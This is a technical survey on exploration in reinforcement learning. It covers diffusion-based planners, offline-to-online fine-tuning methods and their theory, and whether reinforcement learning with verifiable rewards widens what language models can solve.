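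Exploration in these methods comes mainly from the randomness of denoising. *Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning via Q-weighted Variational Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that diffusion policies explore less when they use fewer denoising steps. To counter this, it adds uniformly random actions to the training data. This raises the policy's entropy without computing it, but spreads the extra variation over familiar and unfamiliar actions alike.

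### Searching among generated plans

*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) gives the fullest account so far of a diffusion planner that explores. It attributes the limited progress online to the habit of training generative models as replacements for policies. In its own method, GTP, the diffusion model only proposes sequences of actions, and other networks judge them. Five dynamics models predict the states that a sequence would lead to, a reward model predicts the rewards, and a value function V estimates what follows. For dynamics model i, the score of the first h actions is

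Jᵢ = Σ γᵏ r(ŝₖ, aₖ) + γʰ V(ŝₕ),

where the sum runs from k = 0 to h − 1 and ŝ denotes a predicted state.

To choose an action, GTP runs a beam search:

1. The diffusion model proposes complete sequences, four actions long for walking robots and eight for manipulation tasks.
2. The program scores them on their first action only and keeps the best.
3. It fixes that action in each surviving sequence and makes four copies. It adds some noise to the remaining actions and denoises them again, so that each copy continues differently.
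4. It scores the copies on their first two actions, keeps the best, fixes the second action, and continues to the end of the sequence.
5. The agent executes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

The five dynamics models usually give the same plan different scores, which GTP combines differently for acting and for learning. Suppose they all give plan A a score of 10, but give plan B scores of 4, 6, 8, 9 and 15. When acting, GTP uses the highest score, so it tries plan B. The outcome then becomes training data for all five models. When learning, GTP uses the median, which is 8 for plan B, so one model's overestimate doesn't distort the value function. This is a form of exploration by disagreement, but unlike entropy maximisation, it favours only plans that at least one model scores highly.

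GTP learns from its own plans. It reruns the search from states in its past experience and trains the diffusion model to reproduce the best sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

### Why imitating its own plans is not enough

A planner that imitates only its own samples can stop improving. As training makes the samples more alike, the best hardly differ from the rest, so imitating them changes little. The same can happen to any planner that trains on its own output. *CleanDiffuser* (2024) describes one such planner, AdaptDiffuser, an extension of Diffuser that fine-tunes itself on synthetic trajectories it has generated and selected.

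The theory behind GTP makes the problem precise. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, each round of training changes the probability of a plan a from pₙ(a) to

pₙ₊₁(a) ∝ pₙ(a) · exp(J(a)/λ),

where λ controls how strongly the score counts. Suppose a planner generates plan A 90 per cent of the time, plan B 10 per cent of the time and plan C never. Their scores are 1, 2 and 3, and λ is 1. After five rounds, the planner generates B 94 per cent of the time. It still never generates C, which is the same limit that De Santi and colleagues face.

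The convergence theorem therefore requires the initial model to give near-optimal plans some positive probability. If P is the initial probability of all plans within δ of the best score, then after n rounds the average score falls short of the best by at most

δ + (λ/n) · log(1/P).

The number of rounds a plan needs to overtake another grows only logarithmically with its initial rarity, so plan C would overtake B by the twelfth round even if it had started with a probability of one in a million. But GTP samples 32 candidates for each search, so it would generate such a plan only about once in 31,000 searches. The theorem also assumes that the scores stay fixed, so the planner converges to the plans that its learned models rate best, which may not be the best in reality.

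To add new candidates, GTP takes the best sequences and changes them in four small steps:

a ← a + η∇J(a) + √(2η) · ε,

where ε is random noise. The gradient moves the actions towards a higher predicted score, and the noise varies them. This procedure, known as Langevin sampling, can produce sequences that the diffusion model would almost never generate. In practice its reach is limited. The noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.2 per step, or about 0.4 over four steps, so without a gradient pointing the right way it is unlikely to find a very different plan.

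### What the Walker2d ablations support

GTP's developers removed or replaced one component at a time on Walker2d. The returns are on the robot's own scale, with standard errors over five runs:

| Version | Return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 5,546 ± 201 |
| No new candidates | 1,652 ± 470 |
| Plain random noise instead of Langevin steps | 4,599 ± 529 |
| One dynamics model instead of five | 1,998 ± 475 |
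| No conservative scoring when learning | 3,567 ± 489 |
| No optimistic scoring when acting | 5,238 ± 206 |
| No beam search, only the best of one batch | 3,177 ± 782 |
| Value targets from a single step | 4,556 ± 282 |

New candidates matter most. Without them, the diffusion model collapsed onto a narrow set of plans and the return fell by 70 per cent. Plain noise restored most of the lost return, so having some source of new candidates seems more important than the gradient.

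The case for optimistic exploration is weaker. Removing it lowered performance by 308 points, about as much as the uncertainty in the comparison, although the agent also learned more slowly for most of the run. Walker2d is also a task that ends when the robot falls, and on such tasks GTP uses the median score for acting and the lowest for learning, instead of the highest. It does this because a plan that keeps the robot upright in only one of five models usually fails. On Ant, another such task, this cautious rule did much better than the optimistic one. The Walker2d ablation therefore provides little evidence about choosing the highest score.

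Replacing the five dynamics models with one hurt performance far more, but this change removes the learner's protection against model errors as well as an exploration signal. Since removing the conservative scoring alone lowered performance by about 2,000 points, much of the ensemble's benefit on Walker2d probably came from more careful learning.

### Results without offline data

After a million steps, GTP had the highest average return on all five walking tasks, although its lead over TD-MPC2, another model-based method, was negligible on Ant. The largest difference was on PushT-Vision, where the agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position using only images. GTP succeeded in 99 per cent of trials, while all the learning-based baselines, including Soft Actor-Critic, two diffusion policies and TD-MPC2, scored 0 with the same amount of experience.

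With three million steps, TD-MPC2 reached 97 per cent and the others stayed at 0, so GTP's advantage over TD-MPC2 on this task is that it learns faster. The task also rewards the agent for moving the block closer to its target, so GTP did not have to find a rare success without intermediate rewards.

Another comparison suggests that the diffusion model's proposals matter. A planner that used GTP's dynamics models and value function, but drew its candidate actions from a normal distribution, succeeded in only 33 per cent of the trials. Maps of where the agents moved help explain the difference. Soft Actor-Critic and one of the diffusion policies rarely touched the block, and TD-MPC2 moved widely but without much direction. GTP increasingly concentrated on the block's edges, where pushing has an effect. TD-MPC2 would probably have scored higher than GTP on a measure of state entropy.

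GTP started every run with untrained networks and no recorded data. Its results show that a planner of this kind can explore, but they don't show that online fine-tuning can repair one trained offline. Offline pretraining might even make the theorem's condition harder to meet, because a pretrained diffusion model may have learned to give almost no probability to behaviour missing from its dataset, while an untrained one produces widely scattered actions.

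Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. GTP takes 34 milliseconds to choose an action with eight-step plans, so a million actions take about nine and a half hours, whereas a Decision Diffuser would need weeks, although the two were timed on different hardware. Training is slower, at 157 milliseconds per update compared with 4 for TD-MPC2, but reusing each set of plans for ten updates reduces this to 19 milliseconds with similar results.

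GTP's plans are also much shorter. The Decision Diffuser generates 100 future states for the walking robots, while GTP generates four actions and uses its value function to estimate the return after that. On HalfCheetah, plans longer than four steps lowered the return, which GTP's developers attribute to errors in the learned dynamics. The Decision Diffuser would not have quite the same problem, because it generates all its states together, but scoring its 100-step plans with learned dynamics models would be subject to those errors.

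## What does the offline start contribute once the agent can explore?

The experiments with PPO-DT and GTP did not compare the same online algorithm with and without its offline start, so they can't show what pretraining adds. Researchers have come much closer to that comparison with value-based methods, and theorists have calculated how many online episodes an offline start can save.

### When a good starting policy cannot help further

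Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, consider a learner that has a reference policy and can play each episode either with that policy or with any other. The concentrability coefficient κ measures how well the reference policy covers an optimal one. In a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the learner has two obvious ways to get within ε of the optimal return:

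- It can play only the reference policy and learn offline from the record, which takes on the order of H³Sκ/ε² episodes.
- It can ignore the reference policy and explore from scratch, which takes on the order of H³SA/ε².

Xie and colleagues prove that every method needs at least on the order of H³S · min(κ, A)/ε² episodes in the worst case, so mixing the two approaches can't improve much on whichever one needs fewer episodes.

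The proof uses a problem made up of many separate choices among A actions. Suppose A is ten and the reference policy picks at random among four actions, one of which is the best. Then κ is 4, and using the reference policy cuts the number of episodes by 60 per cent. But the policy does not show which of the four is best, so any learner has to try all four often enough to tell them apart, however cleverly it explores.

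### How existing data save online episodes

That result counts every episode, including those collected by the reference policy. Someone who already has a dataset wants to know how many new episodes it saves. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that when only new episodes count, combining offline and online data can beat using either alone.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, give a simple exchange rate. With N₀ recorded trajectories and N₁ online episodes, the final policy's shortfall is of the order of

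1/√(N₀/C + N₁),

where C is their own version of the concentrability coefficient. If C is 20, then 10,000 recorded trajectories are worth 500 online episodes. If the data miss what a good policy would do, C is very large and the agent is back to learning online. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

If the aim is to lose as little reward as possible while learning, the value of the offline data depends on how well they cover inferior policies, which the relevant C then measures. Data that come entirely from an optimal policy don't show that it is optimal, so the agent still has to try the alternatives to rule them out. In one small experiment with five states and ten actions, the agent lost slightly more reward during learning with such data than with none, because it spent more of its episodes on actions missing from the data.

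Xie and colleagues also found a case where mixing helps even if every episode counts. Suppose the reference policy covers an optimal policy only up to step h. Their algorithm plays the reference policy up to that step and explores from there. Once it can estimate the value of the later steps, it learns the earlier ones offline from the reference policy's data. The number of episodes is of the order of

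[H²hSκ + (H − h)³SAκ²] / ε².

With H = 100, h = 90, A = 10 and κ = 2, this comes to about 1.8 million × S/ε², compared with 10 million × S/ε² for exploring from scratch. Offline learning alone would have no guarantee. Choosing random actions for the last ten steps would give it one, but κ could grow by a factor on the order of 10¹⁰.

In that case the gap in coverage has to come at the end, and the algorithm has to know where it starts. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, allow gaps anywhere. If σ is the fraction of an optimal policy's moves that the data cover poorly, their method needs online episodes of the order of

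H³SA · min(Hσ, 1) / ε².

Hσ is the average number of poorly covered moves per episode. If the optimal policy makes one such move every ten episodes, the agent needs about a tenth of the online episodes it would need from scratch. If it makes one or more per episode, the bound does not guarantee a saving. The total amount of data, offline and online, must also be large enough for the part that the offline data cover. This result is consistent with the worst case of Xie and colleagues, which lacks the structure that σ describes.

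The theorem has a serious weakness as a guide to practice, because its proof requires at least on the order of H¹⁸S¹⁴A¹⁴ online episodes, which is more than 10³⁶ for ten steps, ten states and two actions. The practical lesson is probably the simpler one in *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (Tan and Xu, 2024). Tan and Xu put the offline data into the buffer of an ordinary optimistic online algorithm, which then explores what the data lack. They prove that this helps even when the data don't cover any single good policy.

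In large state spaces, data that cover one good policy can help even more. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of coverage, which can be enough for offline learning, does not make a problem easy to explore. The dataset may therefore contain behaviour that an agent starting from scratch would take far too long to find.

### Why performance falls when fine-tuning starts

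Performance often drops sharply when the agent first goes online. One reason is that offline training never tests the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions, and an online algorithm without pessimism favors the actions that the critic overrates. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that policies can collapse after a switch to such an algorithm, but also finds that continuing with the offline algorithm makes learning slow.

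Pessimistic pretraining can cause the opposite error. Suppose a robot takes an action worth 10 and reaches a state slightly different from any in the data. The best next action is also worth 10, but pretraining has lowered its estimated value to 2 because the data do not contain it. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the update moves the first action's value from 10 towards 1.98. The policy then becomes less likely to choose this good action, and further updates spread the low value to earlier states. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) call this a downward spiral in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*.

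The shift from offline to new data makes the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the conservative method Cal-QL on a simulated kitchen task, with between 0 and 25 per cent offline data in each training batch. The critic fitted the new data well in every case. But the less offline data the batches contained, the larger the critic's errors on the offline data became, and its value estimates for that data diverged.

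With no offline data, Conservative Q-Learning and Implicit Q-Learning fell to near-zero success on this task and never recovered. Cal-QL recovered but did not improve on its starting level. Zhou and colleagues distinguish unlearning, a drop the agent can recover from, from forgetting, which destroys the benefit of pretraining. Some unlearning may be unavoidable when a slight change in an action can determine whether the agent succeeds.

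### Keeping the data or keeping the policy

RLPD, from Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, avoids the drop by not pretraining. It starts with random networks and makes three changes to an algorithm like Soft Actor-Critic:

1. Half of each training batch comes from the offline data and half from the agent's own experience.
2. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic, limits how far its estimates for unfamiliar actions can rise.
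3. The networks make many updates for each step in the environment.

The second change replaces pessimism, the practice of penalising actions that are not in the dataset. Ball and colleagues point out that this penalty is useful offline but discourages exploration once the agent is online.

The fixed split matters when the dataset is large. Without it, if a program loads a million recorded steps into the buffer, the agent's own experience makes up less than 5 per cent of a typical batch after 50,000 online steps. In tests by Ball and colleagues with plentiful medium-quality data, loading the buffer this way helped at first but later fell behind.

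RLPD is a useful control for studies of fine-tuning because it uses the same data as a pretrained agent but without pretraining. On three tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that RLPD learned substantially faster than Cal-QL fine-tuned with its offline data. On those tasks, either pretraining had contributed little or the fine-tuning method had failed to make use of it.

Their own method, WSRL, suggests that waste was at least part of the problem. It keeps the pretrained policy and critic and discards the dataset:

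1. The pretrained policy, with its weights frozen, acts for 5,000 steps to fill an empty buffer.
2. The program then trains the policy and critic with Soft Actor-Critic, using ten Q-functions, layer normalisation and four updates per step, with no pessimism.

The warm-up gives the critic data from the states the policy visits, before any update can damage it. WSRL's performance still dropped at first but recovered quickly, and it learned as fast as or faster than methods that kept the offline data, including RLPD. Without the warm-up, WSRL did worse or varied more between runs. Replacing the warm-up data with 5,000 steps from the offline dataset also worked less well.

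Zhou and colleagues also measured the contributions of the pretrained policy and critic separately. The policy was crucial on the kitchen tasks, while the critic helped most on AntMaze, where the data cover more of the environment. A version with neither pretraining nor offline data failed completely on tasks that need a lot of exploration.

### Three regimes

Whether WSRL or RLPD performs better depends on the task. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared them in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. WSRL did much better on antmaze-large-play, a large AntMaze task, while RLPD won by a wide margin on relocate-binary, in which a simulated hand moves a ball.

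A pretrained policy can perform better or worse than the data it was trained on. Only about 10 per cent of the recorded AntMaze runs reach the goal, while a policy pretrained on them with Cal-QL succeeds 25 per cent of the time. All 36 recorded relocation runs succeed, but the policy pretrained on them succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues therefore propose that fine-tuning should preserve whichever is better, the policy or the data.

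They write the best return reached during fine-tuning as a sum of three parts:

best return = prior knowledge + stability + plasticity.

Prior knowledge is the pretrained policy's return or the average return in the dataset, whichever is higher. Stability is the lowest return during fine-tuning minus prior knowledge, so it is zero or negative. Plasticity is the highest return minus the lowest. If the policy starts at 0.6, the data average 0.4, and the return falls to 0.2 before rising to 0.9, the three terms add up to 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.9.

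This equation is true by definition, so it cannot explain the results by itself. The measure of plasticity is also crude, because an agent that falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and never recovers has a plasticity of 0.4 even though it has learned nothing.

The proposal about what to preserve is testable, however. Li and colleagues combined 21 datasets with three pretraining methods (Cal-QL, ReBRAC, which also constrains the policy, and plain imitation), for 63 settings with ten runs each. In each setting, they compared the better of two methods that preserve the policy with the better of two that reuse the data:

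| Before fine-tuning | Preserving the policy worked better | No clear difference | Reusing the data worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than data (32 settings) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal (8 settings) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Data better than policy (23 settings) | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The prediction was right in 45 settings and the opposite of the result in three. Always guessing that preserving the policy works better would have been right in 27. The rule clearly helps when the policy and data differ a lot, but hardly at all when they are close. Its accuracy also depends on the margin used to define "close". Li and colleagues used 0.05, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance. With a margin of 0.1, the number of correct predictions fell to 37.

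The regime depends on the pretraining method as well as the dataset. On one kitchen dataset with an average return of 0.59, Cal-QL produced a policy that scored 0.76, while the ReBRAC policy scored 0.13 and the imitation policy 0.22. Fine-tuning should preserve the Cal-QL policy, but rely on the data when it starts from either of the other two.

The same experiments give perhaps the best estimate of what pretrained weights contribute. These are the average changes from prior knowledge to the best return during fine-tuning:

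| Fine-tuning method | Policy better: 50,000 steps | Policy better: 500,000 steps | Data better: 50,000 steps | Data better: 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights, warm-up, no offline data | 0.17 | 0.47 | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Pretrained weights, half offline data | 0.16 | 0.42 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| Random weights, half offline data | −0.03 | 0.40 | −0.42 | 0.10 |
| Pretrained weights, half offline data, offline algorithm | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.37 | −0.17 |

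The second and third methods differ only in whether the networks keep their pretrained weights. Where pretraining had produced a good policy, keeping the weights gave an advantage of 0.19 after 50,000 steps but only about 0.02 after 500,000. Where the pretrained policy was poor, keeping the weights eventually hurt performance. On average, pretraining mostly saved time, provided the agent could still train on the offline data, though results varied widely across settings. For a physical robot, saving time may matter most.

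### Training a separate policy for deployment

All of these methods deploy the policy that they fine-tuned. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, use one policy to explore and then train another from scratch for deployment:

1. An exploration policy trains on the offline data, with a bonus for unfamiliar states added to the reward.
2. It collects new data online and continues to train on both rewards.
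3. A new policy trains on all the old and new data with a pessimistic offline method, using only the real reward.

In one example, a robot has to get past a wall to reach a goal worth 1. The recorded runs go over the wall, but the way under it is shorter. Implicit Q-Learning explores only near the recorded route and never finds the shorter one. With a bonus of about 5/√n for a move already made n times, the robot gets under the wall. It then keeps exploring, because a move has to be repeated about 25 times before its bonus falls to the value of the goal. Although no run in the exploration data follows the best route, the second policy finds it by joining pieces of different runs.

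On six hand and kitchen tasks, retraining raised Implicit Q-Learning's average score from 66.7 to 84.3. It raised Cal-QL's average from 65.6 to 75, although Cal-QL's score on one kitchen task fell from 85 to 72. For a hammering task, Mark and colleagues cut off the demonstrations after 20 steps, when the hand had grasped the hammer but not yet hit the nail. The gain was larger on this task, with retraining raising Implicit Q-Learning's score from 6 to 104.

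On the relocation task, adding the bonus made the exploring policy worse, yet a policy retrained on the same data did better than one fine-tuned without a bonus. The new data were valuable, but the agent that collected them had not learned to use them. Retraining with the bonus still in the reward worked much less well, so the benefit did not come just from starting with new networks. Retraining with TD3, which is not designed to be pessimistic about unrecorded actions, failed because the value estimates exploded. Once exploration ends, the data are again a fixed dataset, so retraining faces the usual problems of offline learning.

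### What carries over to sequence models

The lower bound from Xie and colleagues applies to any learner, including a transformer. The experiments with RLPD, WSRL, the three regimes and offline retraining all used actor-critic methods, so they are only indirect evidence about Decision Transformers and diffusion planners.

The downward spiral requires a critic, so it cannot affect the original Online Decision Transformer. It could affect ODT+TD3, the Value-Guided Decision Transformer or DUAL. A warm-up with the frozen policy would be an easy precaution to test.

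The three-regimes rule also implies that fine-tuning should reuse the cloned pen dataset, because its recorded trajectories were far better than those of the pretrained Decision Transformer. GRPO-DT and PPO-DT train only on new episodes. GRPO-DT still matched the recorded trajectories, while PPO-DT made the policy worse, so the results do not show whether the old data would have helped. Adding the old data would be awkward for either method, because datasets rarely include the action probabilities needed to compute importance ratios.

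Offline retraining would be easy to try with a Decision Transformer, but without a value function, the retrained model might miss a route that its own exploration had uncovered. In the wall example, the best route appeared only in pieces, which a return-conditioned model often cannot join.

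## Does online reinforcement learning take language models beyond their pretraining?

Developers fit a language model to a fixed body of text, much as a Decision Transformer learns from recorded trajectories, but on a much larger scale. Many then train it online using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes answers to mathematics or programming problems, a program checks them, and GRPO or a similar method makes the correct ones more likely. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token. The model explores only by sampling its own outputs.

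Suppose a correct solution depends on six choices, and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. The whole solution then has a probability of one in a million. The chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.000064,

or about 0.006 per cent. If all 64 answers fail, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero, and the reward teaches the model nothing. That happens in all but one of about 15,600 groups. When a success does appear, the signal is strong: a single correct answer among 64 has an advantage of 7.9, and each wrong one has −0.13.

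A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is completely missing in the way the untried action C was. But a training run that samples each problem a few dozen times is very unlikely to produce a solution whose probability is one in a million.

### How next-token training creates coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of how well a model covers good answers. Let π be a reference policy that answers well, and π̂ the pretrained model. The coverage profile is

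Cov_N is the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N for a random problem x and an answer y drawn from π.

It is the share of good answers that the model produces at least N times too rarely, so a low value means good coverage.

Suppose there are 100 problems, each with one correct answer, which the reference policy always gives. The model gives the correct answer with probability 0.1 on 70 problems, 0.001 on 20 and one in a million on ten. Cov₆₄ is 30 per cent and Cov₁₀,₀₀₀ is 10 per cent. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, solves about 71 problems with 64 samples and 90 with 10,000. Its failure rates, about 29 and 10 per cent, nearly match the coverage profile. The concentrability coefficient κ depends only on the worst case, so it is a million regardless of the number of samples.

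Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that this match holds in general. With about N samples, best-of-N falls short of the reference policy by an amount on the order of Cov_N, so good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

They also prove that next-token training tends to produce good coverage of its own training distribution. Suppose training chooses among M candidate models, one of which is exactly right, and picks the one that gives n training texts the highest probability. With probability 1 − δ, Cov_N is then at most of the order of

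log(M/δ) / n.

This bound does not include the length of the texts. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of training success, can make a model look much worse than its coverage does. If an answer with a true probability of one in 1,000 never occurs in the training data, the best-fitting model may give it probability zero, which makes the cross-entropy infinite but reduces coverage by only 0.1 per cent. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, coverage sometimes got worse while the fit to the training distribution kept improving.

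The theorem assumes a perfect fit, and Chen, Huang and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent can do worse on long texts. A more basic limit is that the theorem concerns coverage of the training distribution. Its guarantee weakens about tenfold if that distribution gives a correct answer a tenth of the time, and it guarantees nothing about solving the problem if a correct answer almost never appears.

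### A test on one competition problem

To test how much the starting probability matters, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed it directly. They used a problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the correct derivation, left another unmodified, and trained a third to avoid the solution. They then applied reinforcement learning to each copy and measured how often it solved the problem in 128 attempts:

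| Reward | First shown the derivation | Unmodified | Trained to avoid the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Credit for intermediate steps | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

With a pass-or-fail reward, the copy that had seen the derivation learned quickly, while the unmodified one stalled near 10 per cent. A reward for intermediate steps removed the difference. In the example with six choices, a tenth of the samples get the first choice right, so the model can immediately start learning from a reward for that choice. Once it makes that choice reliably, it can learn the next one. The explorer in the combination-lock example learned the same way.

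Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour with almost no support in the original model. The table only partly supports this. A starting success rate of 3.9 per cent is low but not negligible, since a group of eight samples would contain at least one correct answer 27 per cent of the time. The copy that did start near zero never solved the problem, although its partial credit rose to about 0.6. The step rewards also came from a known solution, so they gave the model information that a pass-or-fail check would not.

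The results of training don't depend only on the starting probability. In a simpler test, the models had to produce a film quotation. Qwen2-7B did so 3.5 per cent of the time before training with a pass-or-fail reward and 99.9 per cent afterwards. Its initial success rate was about the same as the unmodified model's on the AIME problem, but its final rate was far higher.

### Can the trained model solve more problems?

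The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't give language models new abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

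For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 has risen from 5 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 has fallen from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. The base model could also solve nearly every problem that the model trained with reinforcement learning could. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning raised the whole pass@k curve, as one would expect when new data adds missing solutions.

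Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already practically 1. Further training on that problem therefore cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers more alike and so lower pass@256 on other problems. In their runs, training from the fifth to the twentieth epoch raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

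They also followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others dropped out, so the total fell. (Some of those failures may have been bad luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts fails 256 times in a row with a probability of 77 per cent.)

Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. GRPO normally subtracts the group's average reward, which would make every advantage zero on such problems. They instead give each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, so training lowers the probability of the sampled errors and leaves more for other answers, including correct ones.

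Their full method gives a problem a weight of 6 if all eight attempts failed, 2.1 after one success and 0.7 after two, and drops it after four. On AIME 2025, the method raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three problems. On the other three benchmarks, the method changed pass@256 by at most 0.4 points. These results are much stronger evidence that training need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve than that training can widen it.

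Other researchers have found gains from longer training, notably with ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test in which training continued for 2,000 steps after performance seemed to have levelled off, and accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. The paper also examines 29 problems that another base model got wrong with its most likely answer but solved after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples. Higher accuracy after long training therefore does not by itself show that a model has acquired a new ability.

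Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine reinforcement learning with solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they find the problems at the edge of the model's ability, train it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then apply GRPO. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions are new data, so the gain cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. But there were only 20 of them per round, and GRPO apparently turned them into a broader improvement.

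### What the starting model has to know

Researchers don't know exactly what most language models were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Pretraining included problems that took two to ten operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

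On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 per cent when the model trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too easy or much too hard. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides, since studies that find no new ability mostly test problems that pretraining already covered well.

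*Primitives and Paths* (2026), by Qu, separates knowing the individual skills from being able to combine them. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught both operations separately to three small language models and then gave them problems that combined two to four operations. Some copies also saw 100 or 300 worked combinations before GRPO. These are the pass@1 scores on new problems before and after GRPO:

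| Worked combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All three models performed the single operations almost perfectly, but without worked examples that combined them, two of the models learned nothing from GRPO. The third, Gemma, improved because it had rare successes to learn from. Qu later found that, before GRPO, Gemma solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

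This is a version of the stitching problem, because a language model trained with a pass-or-fail reward has to generate the whole combination by chance before it can learn from it. Once it occasionally does, reinforcement learning can help it solve new problems as well as make known solutions more reliable. With 300 worked combinations, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's pass@64 from 53 to 97 per cent, so the model solved many problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts.

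Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, challenge the idea that reinforcement learning itself narrows a model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved during pretraining. From the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent, although some runs from such early checkpoints failed. GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretrained checkpoint, but if the model had first trained on written solutions to the same questions, GRPO raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. They therefore attribute the narrowing to the earlier supervised training.

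That explanation doesn't account for all the evidence. In their mathematics tests, Yue and colleagues also studied models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and these still fell behind their base models at large k. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, but the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed more to catch up. Bansal and colleagues' model was also small and early in its training, so it had more left to learn about school mathematics. Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased its gains, but using a model four times as large did not.

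### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model already tends to sample, so the model samples them even more often. Alternatives become rarer, and the next round has fewer of them to reward. Researchers track this by measuring the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that studies of GRPO-style training consistently find such entropy collapse. *R^3* (2026) links early collapse to performance that levels off too soon.

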